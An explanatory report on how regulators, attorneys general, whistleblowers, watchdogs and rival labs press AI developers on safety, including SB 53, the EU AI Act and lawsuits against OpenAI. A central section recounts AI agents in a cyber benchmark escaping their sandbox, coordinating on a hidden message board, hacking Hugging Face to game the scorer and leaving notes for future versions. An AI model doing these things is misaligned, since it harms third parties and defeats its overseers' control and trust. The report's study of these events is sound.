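# Outside parties that press AI developers on safety: regulators, customers and rival labs

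## Who can press an AI developer from outside, and what gives them leverage?

An AI developer, often called a lab, is a company that trains and releases advanced general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their staff decide which dangers to test a model for, how securely to run the tests and when to release the model. An outside party is any person or organization not employed by the developer that tries to change how it handles safety, such as a regulator, customer, competitor or campaign group. An outside party's leverage is anything the developer cares about that the party can give, withhold or impose, such as a fine, a large contract, a bad headline or a test result that nobody else has.

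### What the disputes are about

Many disputes start from a developer's safety framework, its published plan for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of them use thresholds. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises particular safeguards once a model reaches that threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for calling off a release, and eight set conditions for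 halting development. All twelve allow for revision, so a company can change the commitments that outsiders are trying to hold it to.

These frameworks began as voluntary public commitments on safety. The first appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with input from over 100 experts, points out that there is no standard outside audit of whether a company follows its framework. It also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

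An outsider who wants to check whether a developer followed its safety framework usually turns to the system card, the report the developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The card shows how the developer applied the framework's general promises to that model, so a missing or late card can start a dispute even when nothing has gone wrong with the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, lists further duties, including transparency reports, new channels for reporting critical safety incidents, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. According to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, the heavier duties apply from $500 million in annual revenue and fall on companies that build models, not on businesses that use them. Legislators softened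 the bill before passing it. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. They also removed the requirement to publicly disclose risk assessments of models used only internally. Developers instead send summaries of those assessments to a state office in confidence.

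A few kinds of dispute keep coming up. A developer skips a safety report or publishes it late, or releases a model without the safeguards it promised for that level of capability. Sometimes a developer runs a test so loosely that the test does damage. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations during testing. Customers also object when a developer refuses to allow a use they want.

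### The parties and what they hold

| Outside party | What it controls | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators and legislators | Legal duties, fines, in some places access to the market | Slow to act; rules may miss models that a developer uses only in-house |
| State attorneys general (a US state's chief law officers) | Investigations and lawsuits under state law | Need a breach of existing law, and a court that agrees |
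| Customers, including governments | Money: contracts to sign, make conditional or cancel | Most are too small to matter alone, and switching suppliers costs them too |
| Rival developers | Industry norms, joint commitments, informed criticism | Profit from a competitor's trouble, so others discount what they say |
| Watchdog groups and journalists | Reputation; complaints that set regulators moving | No power to compel; depend on leaks and published documents |
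| Outside evaluators | Information: technical findings that others can rely on | Usually need the developer's permission to get in |
| Investors | Capital, and sometimes votes | Want growth, and may hold too few votes to force anything |
| Insurers | The price and terms of cover | Few past claims to price from; a rich developer can go without |

The scarcest of these resources is probably information. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited access to facts about how developers test and monitor their models. This makes the parties depend on one another. A journalist has no power to demand documents, but can give an attorney general the reason needed to demand them. KTVU reports that Google disclosed its own testing break-ins after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

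An outside party also has to choose whether to use its leverage privately or publicly, and whether to act alone or with others. Quiet engagement means pressing a developer in private, through meetings, letters, negotiation or confidential reports. Public pressure means doing so openly, through statements, complaints, lawsuits, boycotts or protest. The two choices are independent, so ten customers can sign a confidential letter and a single attorney general can sue in open court. Collective escalation means several parties acting together, or one bringing in others, after a private or solo approach has failed or seemed too slow.

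Outside pressure can weaken safety as well as strengthen it. A customer can threaten to cancel a contract to get a restriction dropped as easily as to get a test added. Rivals that ship faster with fewer checks put pressure on the developer to loosen its safeguards, even if they demand nothing. A government can also press for looser safeguards, either as a buyer or as a lawmaker.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

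Several of these parties responded after rogue AI agents hacked Hugging Face. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the incident in August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), and California sued the company in November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs.

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. In each task, an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) gets a vulnerable program and must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it broke in. To find the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI (2026) ran the test without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.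 GPT‑5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part.

The agents were supposed to work without open internet access or contact with one another. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Their activity there lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's account of Hugging Face's reconstruction. The only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to cybersecurity benchmarks. They also obtained internal data and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI later said the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services.

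Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. But the later timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and that staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

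According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another on a message board. OpenAI says the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant, and the cybersecurity tests resumed.

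Outside rules are also weakest for models used only internally, as this one was. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the model, and California exempts assessments of internal models from public disclosure.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, pressed mildly for looser safeguards, for a defensive reason. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The investigators switched to GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on their own machines. Hugging Face reported the problem to the providers and added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

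Other people in the industry wanted an explanation. On 23 July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put off journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. The next day Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI said it would publish a technical report after its review. The timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to public pressure, but it was already conducting the review with outside advisers and may have planned a report anyway. OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to study what the agents had done. Both reports came out on 26 August.

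Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, some after noting in their written reasoning that it fell outside their assigned task. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT‑5.6 Sol.

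Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had said in July that the models were after test solutions, and the attorneys general repeated that version in their letter. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's own figures fit this account. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Greenblatt lists other motives that some agents had, including finding solutions to particular tasks and getting hold of shared credentials.

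What outsiders might ask a developer to fix depends on why its agents attacked. If agents were only looking for an answer key, hiding the key better might be enough. But if agents already have the answers and attack a third party to make their cheating look legitimate, that points to a problem in how the company trained the model. OpenAI came to a similar view. It explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the incident mainly as a security issue and later understood that misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what the model's developers intended, had driven it.

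The independent report is the best outside evidence on the incident, but OpenAI set its boundaries. The three investigators spent six days on the premises and studied about 1,300 agent transcripts. There was too much text to read themselves, so they relied for much of it on AI tools that they call often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They did not assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but they say they worried that a report like theirs could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry influenced some of their choices in drafting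 and redaction.

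## How does a safety dispute inside a company reach outsiders?

A developer's own staff usually see a safety problem first. For instance, some OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An employee who thinks the company is mishandling a danger can raise it internally, report it in confidence to a regulator, talk to a journalist or an outside researcher, or resign and say why. In some cases the law also requires the company itself to report an incident.

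### Non-disparagement terms and the "Right to Warn" letter

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

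California has since dealt with part of the complaint. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which SB 53 added and FindLaw reproduces, bars developers from using a contract or policy to stop their safety staff from taking certain serious concerns to the authorities. The section does not cover public criticism of the company.

### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff a way to report a danger or a breach of the law anonymously within the company. The company must update the person monthly on its investigation and, at least once a quarter, share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. The board may therefore not hear of a problem until three months after it is reported, and outsiders hear of it only if the employee also takes it to them.

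The promised anonymity may not hold. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that if only a few people may use the channel, the company can guess who wrote a report, and the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. If the company identified and fired someone who had reported an honest hunch, that person might have no claim under the section.

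### Reporting to the authorities in California

Any employee in California is legally protected when reporting a breach of SB 53 to a government agency. Breaches include making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to follow the company's published safety framework, and failing to report an incident as required.

A danger that breaks no law is harder to report. For such reports, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI finds the phrase unclear, since it might cover everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide. Contractors get no protection because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That excludes many of the people developers hire to attack a model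 in search of its weaknesses.

The danger must also be very large. It has to involve a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. And it must arise in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
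- the model evades the control of its developer or user

No cyberattack counts, however large, if a person directs the model to carry it out. New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, covers significant harm to even one person.

Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They conclude it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. An autonomous cyberattack is one of SB 53's three cases, but the employee would have needed good grounds to expect damage on the scale the law requires, and the actual break-in caused far less.

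In California, a covered employee can take a warning to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The statutory section sets no deadline for the attorney general to respond, and California does not require the attorney general or the federal authority to keep the employee's name confidential.

If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the developer's other duties under SB 53, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, to a higher standard of evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case runs, and an appeal does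 not suspend that relief. An employee who wins may recover legal fees. These rules probably deter retaliation more than the state's fine of up to $10,000 per violation does.

### Reporting in Europe, and the bill in Congress

In late November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a developer. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors, shareholders and managers as well as employees. Users can stay anonymous, write in any official EU language and attach documents. They can follow the report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page.

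The European Commission's whistleblower tool takes reports of breaches of the AI Act. For its first eight months, users had no legal protection if their employer found out. Protection against retaliation under the EU's Whistleblower Directive began on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The tool may be of little use to someone worried about a model that stays inside the company, if the Act does not reach that model.

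The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. This threshold is much lower than California's, which is 50 casualties. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

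In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a vote to open debate on that bill failed in July, and the Senate had not taken it up by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Any bill Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 has to start again. In the House, Lori Trahan is reworking a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to widen the reporting of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

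### Incident reports that the company must file

Mandatory reports can inform regulators without an employee having to risk speaking out. Under SB 53, a developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public may never see the report. The deadline also doesn't begin until the company notices the incident, and OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face break-in later than the victim did.

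The definition is also narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to injury or loss of property
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

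The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would most plausibly have to qualify as deception, and lawyers could argue that either way.

### Journalists and outside researchers

A press report can inform the public, legislators and prosecutors on the same day, and a leak can include documents. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants more lab staff to object in public, cites a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating. On his reading, the bill would have made it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run and would have stopped states from requiring incident reports.

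The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. An employee who goes to the press therefore risks dismissal and possibly a lawsuit for breach of confidence.

Sharing information privately with an outside expert can also get employees fired. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of passing secrets about the internal design of its models to an external safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. A week before the firings, security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the outsider to disappear.

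OpenAI says it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The three told NPR that the company had punished them for being outspoken, as Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. They also say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled, and an outsider cannot settle the dispute without knowing that. Both accounts could be partly true, since the three might have broken a rule that the company would have enforced less strictly against a quieter employee.

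SB 53 would probably not have protected the three for contacting an independent researcher, who is not among the people the law allows staff to tell. But they had also raised safety concerns inside OpenAI. If any of those complaints met the law's conditions and contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired that person anyway. By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had written to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking him to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

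### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune.

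*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Coxon's argument: the safety work is too weak for the competitive pressure on it, researchers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and private companies should not be making this decision alone. He did not claim that the safety work at either company was fake. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. But he had come to believe that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

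Former colleagues backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

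SB 53 would have given Coxon little protection if he had stayed and posted the same thing. Someone who works on pretraining may not count as a covered employee, and a public post is not one of the reporting channels the law protects. He said he was leaving the industry, so he didn't have to worry about finding another job in it.

Politicians used Coxon's words within a day. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him on 9 September and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On the same day, OpenAI called for binding federal rules, including mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents. An AFP story carried by NDTV lists Coxon's post among the things that had raised public alarm, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The post may have affected the timing of OpenAI's statement, but companies seldom reverse their policy on regulation overnight, so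 OpenAI had probably already been preparing it.

Later in September James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, quoted Coxon in a motion asking a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* describes the filing. The motion is one side's argument, and quoting Coxon in it does not mean a court has accepted what he said. He had also left OpenAI months earlier, so he is a better witness to the company's general attitude than to the incidents the motion describes.

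The press coverage of Coxon's posts mentions no document, test result or undisclosed incident. He gave outsiders an insider's judgement, which colleagues then confirmed under their own names. A legislator can use that to show that the concern is genuine, but an investigator would need something to check.

### Are confidential channels enough?

An employee can confidentially report a particular test or decision to someone with the power to demand documents, without telling rivals or attackers how the model works. An internal report may work faster, because the company can fix the problem without waiting for an investigation. On this view, public disclosure adds little except embarrassment.

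A safety report is useful only if the people who receive it can understand it and act on it. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that California's officials could do so as of January 2026. Both the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services need specialist expertise to judge these reports. The emergency office has no clear power to make a company change course, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law. The institute also found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it is the Commission's centre of AI expertise.

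A state lawyer can check without much technical help whether a company published a required document or reported an incident on time, but would find it much harder to judge a warning that a new training method could produce a model nobody can control. California's confidential channels are not currently enough for that kind of warning. The law sends the employee to an office that may not understand the problem and may have no power to act on it. It also does not protect the employee for consulting independent researchers who would understand it.

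Developers still have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A leaked model design could help a competitor or a foreign government build the same system with fewer precautions. When Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access to its systems, it excluded model architectures (the internal designs) because it thought they had a high risk of leaking. California's legislators accepted part of this argument when they let companies file their assessments of internal models confidentially.

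Companies can also argue that people speak more openly when they don't expect their words to appear in a lawsuit. Florida's original complaint in June accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, so a written record of honest disagreement can become evidence against the company that allowed it. But firing critics can also discourage debate. Before he was fired, Korbak posted publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. thezvi quotes that post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* and expects the firings to make other staff more careful about what they say.

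In the OpenAI case, the safety concern involved a trade secret. Today's reasoning models write out their working in text, so researchers can partly see how they reach an answer. The three researchers had warned inside OpenAI that new architectures could make models more capable but also harder to understand or control. To judge that warning, an outside expert would need to know something about the design, which is what OpenAI most wanted to protect. Anthropic's terms would keep the same kind of information from METR.

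## What can regulators and state attorneys general make a developer do?

An employee's warning or an incident report changes little unless someone with legal power acts on it. Regulators and attorneys general have six main tools, listed from mildest to strongest.

| Tool | What the developer has to do | If it refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request | Answer questions or send documents | Often nothing, unless a law makes the request binding |
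| Preservation demand | Keep documents that could become evidence | A court can penalise it later for destroying them |
| Subpoena | Hand over documents or testimony | The authority can ask a judge to enforce it |
| Fine (civil penalty) | Pay | The authority can collect it as a debt |
| Injunction | Do, or stop doing, what a judge orders | Contempt of court, with further penalties |
| Market restriction | Limit, withdraw or recall a model | Larger fines |

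American authorities normally have to persuade a judge before they can make a developer pay a penalty or change what it does. The European Commission can fine a developer without going to court first, though the developer can then appeal to the EU's courts. Authorities do not have to use the tools in order. California went from a subpoena to a lawsuit against OpenAI in under seven weeks. Attorneys general can also negotiate an agreement, as California's and Delaware's did over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

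### SB 53's duties and penalties

SB 53 is the first American law to regulate developers of the most advanced models, as the lawyers Hirst and Hossain point out in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its full set of duties falls on those that also pass the $500 million revenue threshold. Such a company must:

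- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change with its reasons within 30 days
- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency
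- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that in about 26 minutes. Several violations could add up to a few million dollars, which is small for such a company. An official finding that the developer broke its safety promises would probably hurt the company more, because customers, insurers and other states could use that finding.

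Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so customers, watchdog groups and ordinary Californians cannot sue a developer for ignoring its framework. They can send the attorney general evidence, but he does not have to act on it or explain why he hasn't.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been preparing his office for more of this work. He announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain. Those hires might partly address the Institute for Law & AI's doubt about whether the state's officials could judge a technical warning, though a few people will not match the staff of a large developer.

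Developers can also challenge the laws in court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes a challenge by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), to a different California law, AB 2013. That law makes developers publish a summary of their training data, which the company argues violates its First Amendment right to free speech. Some legal experts worry that even if SpaceXAI loses, an appeals court could write a ruling broad enough to undermine other disclosure laws. SB 53 would be an obvious law to challenge next because it depends heavily on published documents.

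### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards when a model reaches that level, meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. That could violate SB 53, though a year earlier it would only have been a broken promise.

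OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It told Nolan that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the system card it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

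The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure. An earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relying on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

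OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that needs frequent human direction has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework and explain why it made the change. By calling its position a clarification, OpenAI could narrow what the framework seemed to require without treating this as a change. Whether the law allows that would depend on how a court read the framework's original text.

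No court has considered the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. The Hugging Face break-in five months later involved other models, so it does not show who was right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Does SB 53 reward vague frameworks?

The dispute suggests a problem with the design of SB 53. The law holds developers to promises they write themselves, so a developer that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk. OpenAI faced a complaint because its framework linked a named capability level to particular safeguards. If it had promised only "appropriate measures", the Midas Project would have had little basis for a complaint. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the law's floor low, saying a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and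 be honest about it.

Under SB 53, a developer can't publish an almost empty framework. The framework has to cover several topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the corresponding safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each topic. The law sets no minimum standards for the thresholds or safeguards.

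If the attorney general sued, a judge would decide what the developer's framework means and could prefer the reading a member of the public would naturally take from it over the developer's own. Vague reassurance is also risky, since a company that tells the public it monitors its models closely can face a deception claim if it doesn't. California brought such a claim against OpenAI in November, under an older law.

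These protections reduce the problem, but I don't expect them to remove it. A company lawyer who read about the Midas complaint would still have good reason to cut specific commitments from the next draft. Reviewers such as METR can compare the drafts and embarrass a company that does this, but it would be more reliable for someone other than the developer to set the minimum content.

### The European Commission's powers

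The EU's AI Act gives developers less discretion. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission, sets out these duties in more detail. A developer that does not sign the code must show that it complies in another way. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

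Since then the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. It can tell a developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can require the developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

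The Commission can also open a structured dialogue with the developer before it orders anything. If the developer offers to fix the problem during those talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with the $1 million California can seek for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring an information request or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer.

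The Commission has started with the mildest of these powers, sending its first binding information requests. These can still be very useful, because outsiders often lack the facts they need to decide whether to act further. The powers are again weakest for models that a developer never releases, since a recall has little effect on a model that nobody in Europe can buy.

### The letter from fifteen attorneys general

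On 3 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face, fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to Altman. Their states included Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, they said OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They relied on public sources, mainly press reports, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's announcement.

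They made three demands:

- preserve all relevant records
- take no action against staff for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities
- stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks, until OpenAI could show that it could run them safely

The first demand, to keep evidence, was the strongest legally. The attorneys general listed eleven categories of material, including earlier break-ins by OpenAI's models, notes that an agent had left for future versions of itself, staff requests for more safeguards, and records about every employee who knew of these things. They warned that OpenAI could face sanctions if it failed to keep the material and they later sued. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep the evidence anyway, but after such a letter it cannot plausibly say it did not know what investigators would want.

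The demand about staff added little legal protection, because the attorneys general could not create new whistleblower rights by letter. But it put OpenAI on notice, and fifteen attorneys general had already told the company not to retaliate when it fired three safety researchers that autumn. The warning doesn't show that the firings were retaliation, and OpenAI denies that they were.

The request to stop testing was the most drastic, and it might have made safety worse if OpenAI had followed it for long. Developers test how well a model can attack software partly to decide which safeguards it needs, and without those tests they could release a dangerous model without knowing it. The attorneys general would accept testing that OpenAI had shown to be controlled, but they did not say what evidence would satisfy them. No judge had ordered OpenAI to comply with any of the requests.

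### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta, a Democrat, was not among the fifteen. He had already investigated xAI over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot. At a conference in September he said his office was examining safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The *Los Angeles Times*' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* reports that he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena that month. He made the subpoena public on 1 October. The headline of Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* suggests that other authorities had sent subpoenas first.

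On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape from. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

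The Hugging Face incident is one of several in the complaint. The state says OpenAI's agents also got into databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. It says agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

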